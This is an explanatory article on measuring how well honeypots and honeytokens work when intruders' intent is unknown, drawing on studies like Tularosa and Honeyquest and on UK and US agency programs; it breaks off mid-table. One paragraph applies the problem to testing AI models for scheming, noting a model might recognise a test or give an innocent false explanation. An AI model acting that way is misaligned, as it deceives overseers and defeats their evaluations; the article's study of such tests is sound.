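# Evaluating honeypots and other decoys when the adversary's intent cannot be observed

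## What a decoy alarm shows and what it leaves unknown

In computer security, a decoy is a fake system, account, file or opportunity that a defender sets up. Nobody needs it for their work, so any use of it is suspicious. Companies use decoys to detect intruders who have got past the passwords and firewalls, and employees who look where they shouldn't. Researchers use them to study how attackers work and, more recently, to find out whether AI models misbehave when they get the chance. Judging how well a decoy performs is often harder than building one, because the evaluator has to know which visitors were hostile and the decoy records only what they did.

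A user account for a person who does not exist is one of the simplest decoys. FDD (2021), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, compares two alerts that reach a security team on the same day. One concerns odd activity on the account of Smith, a real employee, and someone has to decide whether it is worth looking at. The other concerns activity on the account of Jones, an invented employee.

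A honeypot is a decoy system or situation that invites misbehavior so that the defender can detect and study it. One example is a spare computer that looks like the office file server but that nobody there uses. Some honeypots only imitate a few services, while others are real machines with real software. Spitzner (2003) explained in *Honeypots* that real machines let the defender watch everything an attacker does after breaking in, at the risk that the attacker uses the machine to harm others.

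A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when someone reads or uses it. The word "honeytoken" dates from 2003, but the technique is older. Spitzner's follow-up article for the security company Symantec (2003) mentions map publishers who added fake towns to find out whether competitors were selling copies of their maps.

For most of the time since, decoys have remained a tool for specialists. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance meant to change that. The decoys it suggests include fake administrator passwords, decoy folders on executives' desktops and a bogus spreadsheet on a shared drive (Zorz, 2026, *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*). Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, is less sure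 that decoys will catch on. He has seen enthusiasm for them rise and fade several times, and has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires them.

### Why defenders like them

The case for decoys is that they have no real activity, so in theory they should receive no traffic, and any they do receive is probably trouble. Ordinary detection software has to pick out the bad part of real activity that is nearly all innocent. Spitzner put the difference at ten alerts a day where other tools produce 10,000, few enough for one person to read. CISA likewise promises "high-fidelity alerts" in its guidance, according to gHale (2026) in *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies*.

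The claim that decoy alarms are few and the claim that they are precise need different evidence. Anyone can check the first by counting the alarms. Checking that they are precise, meaning that hostile people caused most of them, requires finding out who caused each one and why. People often use the first claim as a substitute for the second. In *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2017) noted that a low or even zero rate of false alarms is a popular argument for decoys, and that they knew of no experiment that had tested it for web applications.

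### The act, the permission and the aim

Suppose a company puts a decoy folder named "Payroll" on its network, and the folder raises three alarms in a week. Each time, the log entry shows the same thing, that an account opened the folder and listed its contents. Monday's alarm came from an employee who wondered what her colleagues earn. Wednesday's came from a vulnerability scanner, a program the company's security team runs to check every machine and folder it can reach for weak spots. Friday's came from an intruder with a stolen password.

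The number of correct alarms depends on what counts as correct. If an alarm is correct whenever somebody opens the folder, all three were. If the visitor must also be unauthorized, two were correct, because the security team had authorized the scanner to look everywhere but nobody had authorized the employee to read payroll files. If the test is intent, the aim behind the act, only Friday's alarm was correct. The decoy's precision for the week is therefore 100%, 67% or 33%, and nothing in the log favors one figure over the others.

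Writers on decoys sometimes switch between these standards without saying so. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, treats access to a honeytoken as a sign of malicious activity, which is a claim about intent. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens that fit a particular organization, calls any interaction with a decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". That is a claim about authorization, and Wednesday's scanner is a counterexample even to that. Spitzner's phrase, "unauthorized or malicious", covers both standards without separating them.

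In Spitzner's best-known example, a hospital loads a false patient record under the name John F. Kennedy into a database that hundreds of staff may search. No such patient exists, so no one has a medical reason to open the record, and an employee who does so has most likely broken the privacy rules. That is a fair inference about authorization, but it leaves open whether the employee was nosy or meant to sell the file to a newspaper. Elsewhere in the Symantec article, Spitzner concedes that a decoy alarm does not establish intent. Someone who copies a decoy research plan may be "a confused employee looking where they shouldn't", or may be knowingly after documents that are off limits, and the defender will need other tools to tell which.

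The employee on Monday and the intruder on Friday are especially hard to tell apart because the intruder is using an employee's account. CISA wrote its guidance largely because many organizations cannot detect attackers who log in with legitimate passwords and use tools already on the machine.

People who have permission to use data may also intend to misuse it. *WiP: Deception-in-Depth Using Multiple Layers of Deception* (2024) summarizes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers. They earned a commission on each loan they approved for the bank, and a larger one if they misused the data and steered the customer to a private lender. Their job required reading loan requests, so an alarm on reading would not have distinguished misuse from normal work. The experimenters instead mixed in fake requests that promised large commissions and watched for diversions. When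 fakes made up 20% of the list, they detected every loan that the students diverted. The decoy worked in this experiment because the designers tied the alarm to an act that the job did not require.

Evidence about intent usually has to come from what the visitor does next. Spitzner suggested planting an email in a manager's inbox that contains a login for a fake finance server. A person who reads the email and then logs in with the fake password has taken two steps, and the second is hard to take by accident. In the 1980s the astronomer Cliff Stoll planted files for a hacker he was tracking, and the hacker's choices showed what he was after. Each further step makes an innocent explanation less plausible, but the defender still has to infer intent from actions. A defender who waits for the second step also misses every intruder who stops after the first.

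### Four measures and one equation

Suppose the defender settles on intent as the thing to score against. Four quantities then matter:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of hostile actors that the decoy catches.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless actors that the decoy leaves alone. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that hostile actors caused.
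- The **base rate** is the share of all actors, or of all sessions, that are hostile.

People often confuse a detector's precision with its specificity, but the two can differ widely when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considers an imaginary small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in a thousand, its specificity is still 99.9%, but its precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

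The inputs are his assumptions, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event, and it explains the appeal of decoys. When almost everyone is harmless, alarms are usable only if the false-positive rate is tiny. A decoy may achieve that rate because ordinary work rarely touches it.

Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate together fix how often the alarm goes off:

alarm rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

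The first product is the hostile sessions that the decoy catches, and the second is the harmless sessions that set it off. Epidemiologists use the same identity for blood tests, with "apparent prevalence" in place of the alarm rate. *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation* (Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which 20% of a population is infected and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test comes back positive for 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of people.

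One can also run the equation backwards. Solved for the base rate, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

base rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 24% of people test positive and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the formula gives the true infection rate of 20%. This only works for someone who already knows the sensitivity and specificity. Bad values can produce nonsense. If only 5% of people had tested positive, the same formula would put the share of infected people at about −7%. (The paper prints −48%, apparently a slip.) Manufacturers publish figures for their tests, but Speybroeck and colleagues warn that these vary with local conditions, such as the laboratory staff's experience or the presence of similar organisms that interfere with the test. For a decoy, local conditions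 would include how many scanners the company runs and how curious its employees are. Without outside knowledge of that kind, the defender has one equation with three unknowns: the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

### Twenty alarms in 10,000 sessions

For example, a decoy might raise 20 alarms in 10,000 sessions, never more than one per session, for an alarm rate of 0.2%. At least three different situations could produce this record.

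| Situation | Hostile sessions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect decoy, 0.2% of sessions hostile | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Decoy that catches one in ten, 2% of sessions hostile | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0 | 100% |
| Decoy that misfires in 0.2% of sessions, none hostile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

In the first case, the company has few attackers and an excellent detector. In the second, it has ten times as many attackers and misses nine out of ten of them. In the third, it has no attackers and will spend its time interrogating staff who only clicked on the wrong folder. Mixtures of these cases would also fit the record. A longer record, such as 2,000 alarms in a million sessions, would give a more precise alarm rate but would not show which explanation is correct.

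Specificity is at least 99.8% in every row, which is almost inevitable because a decoy that rarely goes off cannot be going off for many harmless people. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of no more than 0.2% in all three situations, including the one in which every alarm is false. A low false-positive rate is the easiest thing to show about a decoy, but by itself it is very little evidence of who set off the alarms.

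Investigating the 20 alarms well enough to establish the intent behind each would separate the third row from the other two, which is worth a lot. It would not separate the first row from the second, because all 20 alarms are real in both. Those rows differ in the 9,980 sessions that raised no alarm, which contain either no attackers or 180, so investigators would have to examine some of these sessions too. If 180 of them are hostile, or about 1.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain no attacker about one time in six. Even when the sample did contain an attacker, the investigators would have to recognize the attacker without the help of an alarm.

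Borrowing error rates from elsewhere is easier but less reliable. If a trial at another company found a sensitivity of 90%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would estimate about 17 hostile sessions from the 20 alarms at a specificity of 99.95%, 11 at 99.9%, and zero at 99.8%. Few trials involve enough harmless users to tell these specificities apart. Speybroeck and colleagues prefer to enter each error rate as a range, with a probability for each value, and report how the answer changes across it. This represents the uncertainty better, but the result then depends on the judgment of whoever chose the ranges. Using several different tests on the same subjects can sometimes provide the additional equations needed to estimate the error rates, as tuberculosis researchers have tried to do.

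### When nothing happens

A decoy that raises no alarm for a year is no easier to interpret. Perhaps no adversary came, or one came but never encountered the decoy. As Spitzner pointed out, a honeypot captures nothing of an attack on the machine next to it. The adversary may also have recognized the decoy and avoided it, or opened it without setting off an alarm. The *WiP* paper mentions that decoy files designed to signal their owner when opened may not do so if a thief opens them offline.

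Attackers may recognize a honeypot, because they have good reason to look out for one. Rowe writes in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Honeypot Counter-Counterdeception* that most attackers don't want defenders to learn their methods, and that many will leave a machine they suspect is a honeypot. Some automated attacks check for software that often accompanies monitoring, and shut themselves down if they find it.

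Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes a case in which the experimenters knew that attackers were present. A team of three professional testers attacked a live research network, and before one of the rounds they received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected. But they now knew what triggered an alert, and they avoided detection by using slower, older methods and sending no traffic of their own over the network. Ferguson-Walter reasonably counts the slowdown as a win for the defender, but the decoys' alarms did not record it, and anyone who read only the alarm log would have concluded that no attacker was present.

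Rowe proposed a way to estimate how many attackers leave because they notice something. The defender runs a honeypot and counts the attacks that break off, then removes one suspicious feature and counts again. The rise in attacks indicates what share of attackers had been noticing that feature. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's identity or motives, but it does need a steady supply of attackers whose mix stays the same between the two counts. A machine on the open internet might get that, but a company worried about one dishonest accountant will not. The method also can't measure the effect of a feature that the defender never thought of removing.

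How much a decoy's silence should reassure a defender depends on its sensitivity, the probability that it catches an intruder who is present. Consider a defender who thinks there is a 50% chance that an intruder is on the network, and who has a decoy that never gives false alarms. If the decoy would catch nine intruders in ten, a month without an alarm lowers the probability of an intruder to about 9%. If it would catch one in ten, the probability only falls to 47%. The defender can't estimate the decoy's sensitivity from its silence.

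The base rate also makes a decoy's silence look more informative than it is. Axelsson showed that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however poor the detector. In the second row of the table, the decoy misses nine attackers in ten, yet more than 98% of the quiet sessions are harmless. That percentage would be nearly as high if the decoy never raised an alarm.

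AI models raise the same problem. Some developers worry about scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. To check for it, a tester can give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password it should not use, and see what it does. If the model uses the password, it may be scheming, but it may also have misread its instructions or assumed it had permission, much as Wednesday's scanner had permission to open every folder. If it leaves the password alone, it may have no bad goal, may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have recognized the test. Researchers now try to measure separately whether models recognize tests. Asking the model why it acted as it did is worthwhile but not conclusive, because a scheming model would also have reason to give the innocent explanation.

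## Experiments with attackers whose role is known

Experimenters can establish ground truth by recruiting the attackers themselves. If everyone on a test network was hired to break into it, any visitor who sets off no alarm is an attacker the decoys missed. Defenders on a live network don't know in advance which visitors are hostile. Major, Souza and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data*, point out that defenders often learn about a skilled intruder only late in the attack, if at all, and then have to guess what the intruder wanted. AI researchers do much the same as these experimenters when they build model organisms, which are models that they deliberately prompt or train to have a known bad disposition.

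### The Tularosa study

The three professional testers who learned to avoid decoys by reading the manual were in a pilot for a much larger experiment. In the pilot's first round, they knew nothing about decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on the testers' part of the network but received 83% of the testers' exploits, which are attempts to break in through a software flaw. Ferguson-Walter recalls that when the exploits failed, the testers tended to blame their typing or their tools. The pilot had only one team and no comparison group.

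*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the larger experiment, which ran mostly in 2017. US companies bid for a contract to supply professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. More than 130 took part, with an average of eight years in cybersecurity. Each worked alone in a cubicle for two days, on a separate copy of a simulated company network. The network had 50 real machines and 130 user accounts, and the staff had created files and logs to make it look in use. The main comparisons come from the first day.

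Each participant played a member of a skilled hacking group that already had a foothold in the company. Their instructions were to find valuable machines and ways into them, and to collect as much information as possible in a day without spoiling later operations. The researchers set no target file because they wanted to see what participants thought was worth taking.

The researchers added 50 decoys to some copies of the network and told some participants, "There may be deception on the network." Combining these two conditions gave four groups. The simple decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines do, but every attempt to log in or break in failed.

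The researchers recorded keystrokes, screens and network traffic. Participants also posted their findings in a chat program during the day and wrote a report at the end. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* to work out how far each person had got. They analyzed 123 of the 139 participants and dropped the others, mostly because of a late start or faulty data collection. EternalBlue, which appears in the table, is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing that worked on several of the real machines.

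| First-day results | No decoys, not told | No decoys, told | Decoys, not told | Decoys, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| People who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes to first decoy alarm, average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
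| Decoy alarms per person, average | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Attackers accomplished less on the networks with decoys. They reported fewer successful exploits, sent about a quarter less data to real machines, and named fewer real machines in their commands (23 on average, against 32). Six of the 60 attackers on networks with decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 on networks without them.

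Some of these differences could be due to chance. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the decoys had no effect, is 0.011 for the reported exploits, 0.022 for the data sent to real machines and 0.055 for the stolen files. The last figure just misses the customary cutoff of 0.05, although the researchers treat it as significant in their discussion. They tested every comparison they had planned, but for lack of space they published only the significant results and a few near misses, so readers can't tell how many tests found no significant difference. Two of the published p-values look like misprints. The paper gives 0.0034 for the use of a stolen administrator account and "< .01" for the number of real machines named in commands, but the test statistics printed beside them imply about 0.03 in both cases.

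The overall finding is probably right anyway. In *The Moonraker Study* (2020), Shade, Rogers and colleagues ran a separate controlled experiment with a different kind of deception. The attacked computer itself gave false answers to some commands. Fewer participants completed their task when the deception was on, and those who did took longer.

On the Tularosa networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address contained a decoy's address. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count this as wasted effort, but half of the machines were decoys, so people choosing at random would produce about the same figure. The result suggests that attackers couldn't tell the decoys from real machines, but it is not evidence that the decoys attracted them. In the pilot the decoys clearly did attract the testers, because they went for the machines that looked most vulnerable.

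Adding 50 decoys also doubled the number of machines to search, and 50 uninteresting real computers might have slowed attackers down too. The researchers considered replacing real machines with decoys, which would have kept the total constant, but chose to add decoys because that is what companies do. A company that buys decoys gets both effects, so separating them matters less to the company than to someone trying to explain why decoys work.

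### Which alarm counts

All 60 participants on networks with decoys set off a decoy alarm before they reported breaking into a real machine. That is a measured sensitivity of 100%, and with 60 participants the true sensitivity is unlikely to be below about 95%.

However, a single packet reaching a decoy was enough to set off the mildest kind of alert, a "touch" alert. Scanning a whole network sends packets to every machine on it, and participants who had not been told about deception averaged nearly 12,700 touch alerts each. On a live network, the security team's vulnerability scanner would set off the same alert.

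The strictest alarm required an attempt to log in to a decoy, either by hand or through an exploit. Harmless software is much less likely to do that, although some scanners do. This alarm detected 22 of the 30 uninformed participants (73%) and 11 of the 30 informed ones (37%). Because each group had only 30 people, the uncertainty ranges are wide, roughly 56% to 86% for the uninformed and 22% to 54% for the informed. The sensitivity of the same decoys was 100%, 73% or 37%, depending on which alarm the defender used and what the attackers had heard.

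The difference between these sensitivities matters to anyone who borrows the figures. Suppose a company catches 20 intruders through decoy logins and knows that none of the alarms was false. It would estimate a total of about 27 intruders if it assumed a sensitivity of 73%, and about 54 if it assumed 37%.

### Telling attackers about the decoys

A decoy can hamper an attacker who never touches it. An attacker who suspects that some machines are fake may hesitate over the real ones, check everything twice or leave. The group that heard the warning but had no decoys was included to isolate the effect of this suspicion.

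The idea had looked promising in the pilot. In one round, the three testers were told that the network had decoys when it had none. They spent a lot of time looking for decoys, confidently labeled some real machines as fake, and never realized that there were no decoys.

The evidence from the Tularosa study was weaker. Some people who were warned but had no decoys on their network blamed imaginary traps, and one wrote that the network "was filled with deception". On average this group reported 4.8 successful exploits, against 8.4 for people who had neither decoys nor a warning. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning alone. They suspect this is because the simulated network lacked the unexplained oddities that a nervous intruder on a real network might mistake for a trap. This explanation is plausible, but another experiment is needed to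 test it.

The warning may also have been too weak to test the idea. At the end of the first day, participants described how strongly they believed there had been deception, and two raters scored their answers from 1 to 5. The presence of decoys raised the average from 2.19 to 3.60. The warning raised it only from 2.58 to 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). Participants who received no warning also had some reason to suspect deception, because they had been told in their contract that the exercise would measure the effectiveness of defensive software.

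The warning seems to have mattered more when decoys were present. Informed participants aimed a popular attack tool at twice as many decoys as uninformed participants did, and set off their first alarm nine minutes sooner. According to Ferguson-Walter, they also misidentified 45% more machines, for example by taking a decoy for a real machine or the reverse. The one participant who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for fakes, and complained that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

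Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, contrary to the common view that deception has to stay hidden. Their results tend to support this for slowing attackers down, since the informed group with decoys made the least progress on several measures. The results for catching attackers are mixed. The informed group set off more alarms in total, but half as many of its members tried to log in to a decoy. The login counts alone could reflect either slower progress or avoidance, but the researchers attribute them to slower progress because the informed participants kept setting off other decoy alarms all day.

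A defender who announces the decoys and then watches only for logins might see the number of detected intruders fall by half. The log would look the same whether the announcement had scared intruders off, slowed them down or taught them what to avoid. To tell these effects apart, the defender needs a comparison group and a record of what the attackers did elsewhere on the network, both of which the Tularosa study had.

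How much attackers are told about the decoys probably matters too. The pilot testers became cautious when they heard that decoys were present and had already fooled them. The Tularosa participants got one vague sentence about deception, and many apparently went looking for it. Ferguson-Walter now thinks that sentence was too open to interpretation and recommends that future studies define their terms for participants.

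### Where the harmless users come in

The Tularosa network had no ordinary users who could set off a false alarm, so the study could not measure specificity, and precision was necessarily 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't test the standard argument, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues repeat, that decoys produce few false positives "by design".

Han and colleagues tried to measure both error rates in two trials of the same set of traps. They built a program that sits in front of a website and adds fake elements to its pages, such as extra cookies, hidden form fields, a bogus administration area and flaws that return realistic database errors. The program removes the fakes from incoming requests so that they never reach the real website.

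To measure sensitivity, the researchers asked 150 people to find vulnerabilities in an online shop built for the purpose. Of those who successfully exploited at least one vulnerability, 64% triggered a trap. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020), a later paper on web decoys, reports that 56% of all 150 participants in the same exercise did so. The two figures are compatible because the second also includes participants who failed to exploit any vulnerability. Even when everyone is assigned the role of attacker, evaluators still have to decide whether to count those who failed. The 64% figure is more useful to a defender who mainly fears successful break-ins.

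To measure specificity, Han and colleagues ran the same kinds of traps for seven months on a working content management system with 258 regular users, and had no false alarms. This is much better evidence than an argument about what users ought to do. However, zero out of 258 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2% of users setting off a trap over such a period, which could put more than 100 people under suspicion in a company with 10,000 users. The result also depends on the assumption that the regular users were harmless, whereas the role of the 150 attackers was known because the experimenters had assigned it.

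The study's attackers and ordinary users were different people on different websites, which is easy to miss. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) describes the work as a hacking game with 258 participants, but 258 is the number of ordinary users.

Han and colleagues placed their traps by following a standard guide to testing websites for weaknesses, so the traps sat where a trained tester would look. This sensible placement probably helped against participants who were hunting for weaknesses in the usual way. But Han and colleagues expect an automated script written for one known flaw to miss the traps, because it sends only the request it needs. The 64% therefore applies to people exploring an unfamiliar website by hand. The researchers recommend using decoys alongside other detection methods and doubt that decoys are enough on their own.

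### Cheaper experiments

In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) avoided the expense of hiring more than 100 professionals for two days by using a simulated hacking game called HackIT. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and an online marketplace for small jobs. Applicants had to answer seven of ten security questions correctly, and 48 of those who passed took part. Each had an hour to steal files of credit card PINs from a network of 40 machines, 20 of which were honeypots.

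Attackers in the game gained 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot. They received a $12 fee and could earn a bonus of up to $10. The instructions warned everyone that defenders might use deception, so the game had no comparison group that hadn't been warned. The penalty did, however, give attackers a reason to avoid honeypots.

The experiment compared three networks. In the first, the honeypots had the telltale features of default honeypot software, such as an outdated operating system and hardly any running programs. In the second, Aggarwal and colleagues disguised the honeypots as real machines. In the third, they also disguised the real machines as honeypots, on the theory that attackers might then avoid them. The groups assigned to these networks had 14, 13 and 21 members, respectively.

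Honeypots attracted a larger share of attempted break-ins on both networks with disguises than on the one without (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0001). Disguising the real machines as well did not significantly increase that share further.

The game's scoring may have produced much of this effect. An exploit always worked on an undisguised honeypot, but it worked only 40% of the time on a disguised honeypot or an ordinary real machine, and 80% of the time on a disguised real machine. Participants who ignored the disguises, picked machines at random and kept trying each one until they got in would have needed one attempt for each undisguised honeypot and an average of two and a half for each disguised one. The success rates alone would then have raised the honeypots' share of attempts from 29% on the undisguised network to 50% with disguised honeypots and 67% with everything disguised.

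The other measures fit this explanation. The share of successful break-ins that hit honeypots did not differ between the groups (p = 0.60), and neither did the final scores. Theft from honeypots was higher with the disguises. Aggarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but at p = 0.053 it falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment is at best weak evidence that disguises work.

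Its participants could run a command that estimated whether a machine was deceptive. The command took ten seconds, and the instructions described it as only 50% reliable. Participants still used it often, and more than half said it had influenced their choice of targets.

Kahlhofer and colleagues went further and replaced the hacking with a questionnaire called Honeyquest. It shows people what an attacker might see after getting into a system, such as a list of files or the technical header of a web page. Participants can mark each line as something they would try to exploit, mark it as a trap, or leave it alone. They have fallen for a decoy if they mark it as something to exploit, and spotted it if they mark it as a trap.

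Seventy-seven people started, and the analysis included the 47 who answered at least eight questions. Of these, 35 were security professionals and 12 played in hacking competitions. Together they gave 3,669 answers about 25 decoy techniques, 19 genuine security risks and a set of ordinary screens, taking a median of 19 seconds per answer.

Participants fell for the decoy in 37% of the answers that included one, and spotted it in 15%. The differences between techniques are more useful than the average. A file named "private-key.pem" tempted participants in 66% of answers. "passwords.txt" tempted them in 46%, but they marked it as a trap in 49%, so an obvious name can be both tempting and suspicious. "SPAM_list.pdf" tempted them in only 17%. Each file appeared in just 32 to 58 answers, so small differences between names mean little.

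Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether a decoy draws attention away from a real weakness. They showed the same person a screen with a genuine flaw, once with a decoy added and once without. Across 216 such pairs, participants marked the real flaw 87 times without a decoy and 68 times with one, or 22% fewer. The comparison covered only five techniques, and most of the evidence comes from two of them, both fake lines in a web page's header. It does show that a decoy can protect something even if no one acts on the decoy.

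The 37% is not an estimate of sensitivity, because participants knew there were traps, saw every decoy without having to find it, and risked nothing by marking too much. In 44% of answers about ordinary screens, they marked something as worth exploiting, and one participant said it was "better [to] mark too much than too little". The questionnaire is better suited to choosing between decoys than to predicting how many intruders a decoy will catch.

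Computer simulations are even cheaper, but researchers have to assume how attackers behave instead of observing them. In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023) tested honeypots against three scripted attackers. An attacker that broke into a honeypot automatically lost. Such a simulation can help a defender decide how many honeypots to deploy if real intruders behave like the scripted ones.

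### From volunteers to intruders

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose professionals because they doubted that researchers can learn much about serious attackers from experiments on students and online workers. Aggarwal and colleagues accept that their participants' inexperience may have affected the results. Kahlhofer and colleagues consider their participants' skills very similar to those of real attackers, but concede that nobody can tell whether real attackers would behave the same way. Some of their participants objected that people always act differently in surveys.

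Honeyquest answers the objection by noting that its questionnaire results agree with earlier findings. In one earlier study, researchers put fake files on public file-sharing sites and counted how often strangers tried to download them. The questionnaire included three of the same file names, and its results ranked them in the same order. This is encouraging, but three items would fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

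Even professional red teamers differ from intruders in ways that affect the results. Nobody was defending the Tularosa network, and participants faced no consequences for being noisy. They had one day, although more than half said their usual jobs last a week or more. Ferguson-Walter thinks the time limit probably made many of them more aggressive or less cautious. Hurried attackers with nothing to fear should set off more alarms, so the measured sensitivity may be too high. A one-day exercise also cannot show how long a patient intruder would stay unnoticed, which is one of the things companies most want to know.

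But the decoys in the study were basic, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect more realistic ones to have a greater effect, so they suggest treating their results as a lower baseline. That is reasonable as a claim about decoy quality, but the results would be a lower baseline for real intrusions only if better decoys made up for the greater care of real attackers. No experiment has compared the two effects.

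Red teamers also differ from criminals in motive. Assigning roles tells the experimenter enough to count hits and misses, but it doesn't give the red teamer a criminal's reasons for attacking or giving up. A contractor who suspects a trap can carry on and put it in the report, while a thief may leave and a dishonest employee may never start. The Tularosa participants also scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness than a large sample of internet users. Researchers have yet to document how red teamers and criminal hackers differ in their reactions to decoys.

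## Scoring decoys on live networks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is trying to find out how decoys perform in organizations that face real intruders. In 2024 it asked UK organizations to deploy them at scale so that it could build what its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called an "evidence base", Infosecurity Magazine reported. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the agency wants to know whether decoys help organizations find intruders who are already inside, whether they keep catching new ones, and whether attackers behave differently when they know that decoys are in use across the country.

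An organization can show that it found a hidden intruder if it searches the machine after an alarm and finds, for example, malicious software that had been there for months. To show that decoys reliably catch new intruders, it would also have to know about the ones they missed. Showing that decoys changed attackers' behavior is even harder, because the organization would have to know how the attackers would have behaved without the decoys.

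### What the British trials found

The NCSC published its first findings in December 2025. The trials involved 121 organizations, 14 companies that sell decoys and ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to the computers that run industrial machinery. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to combating hackers* reports that most of the organizations thought decoys could offer real value, particularly for detecting new kinds of threat and learning about attackers. These are users' opinions, though, and organizations that join a decoy trial are probably more interested in decoys than most.

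The agency also found a lack of outcome-based metrics, which measure what the decoys achieved rather than how many were running or how often they were triggered. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists five findings, including that such metrics "are not always easy to generate and require development". None of the five gives a number of intruders caught or a rate of false alarms.

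The NCSC found that vendors use inconsistent terms, so a buyer can't easily compare their results. The Tularosa decoys detected from 37% to 100% of attackers depending on which alarm counted, and results from two vendors who both advertise "detections" could differ as much. The NCSC also warned that badly configured decoys may miss threats and give a false sense of security, or even let attackers in. A lack of alarms can mean either that a decoy has stopped working or that the network has no intruders.

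The program's targets are much larger than its trials so far. The NCSC wants at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organizations' own networks, 200,000 in cloud environments and two million honeytokens.

*Beyond the Perimeter*, a post by the security company Horizon3.ai, which worked with the NCSC on the program, goes too far in calling the trials "impartial, real-world validation". The trials showed that many kinds of organization can use decoys and like them, but validation would need a measure of success, and the NCSC found that such measures were lacking. The NCSC was more careful in its *ACD6 full report*, an earlier review of its wider Active Cyber Defence program, where it admitted that gaps in the evidence made it hard to be definitive about impact.

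### What CISA proposes to measure

Starks (2026), in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*, reports that CISA's 22-page guidance of September 2026 is the agency's first on decoys. The guidance focuses on honeytokens inside an organization's own network. CISA writes that any interaction with one "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity". This is more cautious than the vendors' usual claim, but it still combines two different standards, whether the activity was malicious and whether it was unauthorized.

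gHale lists four advantages that CISA expects from decoys, and only one of them is a quantity: a shorter mean time to detection, the average time between an intruder's arrival and the moment the defender notices. It sounds like exactly what a defender should want to reduce. But the average includes only the intrusions that somebody eventually finds.

Mean time to detection can rise even when decoys make a network safer. Suppose a company finds three intruders in a year, after 10, 20 and 30 days, for an average of 20 days. It then installs decoys. The next year it finds three similar intruders just as quickly, and the decoys also expose a fourth who had been hiding for 100 days. The average doubles to 40 days. False alarms lower the average, because a company that mistakes a nosy employee for an intruder records an intrusion detected within seconds. To calculate the mean, investigators therefore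 have to decide who was hostile and when each intruder arrived, and they often have to guess the arrival date.

CISA also tells organizations to check which techniques in a catalog of known attacks their decoys might detect, and then to test the decoys with simulated attacks. Zorz describes the guidance's example, in which a medium-sized water company picks its most important assets, designs decoys around them and has testers attack. This is good advice because a simulated attack shows whether the alarm works and whether anyone responds, and the company knows who the attacker is. But it can't show how often innocent staff will set off the decoys, or whether the decoys would catch an intruder whose methods the testers didn't think to imitate.

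### Counting what visitors do

Defenders who don't know a visitor's intent can still measure what happens at the decoy. The table lists five common measures, what each would show if every visitor were hostile, and how each can improve even when protection doesn't.

| Measure | If every visitor were hostile | How it can improve without better protection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | How much attack activity reaches the decoys | One visitor scans the network repeatedly |
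| Time to first alarm | How long an intruder works before touching a decoy | The defender makes the alarm so sensitive that harmless software sets it off first |
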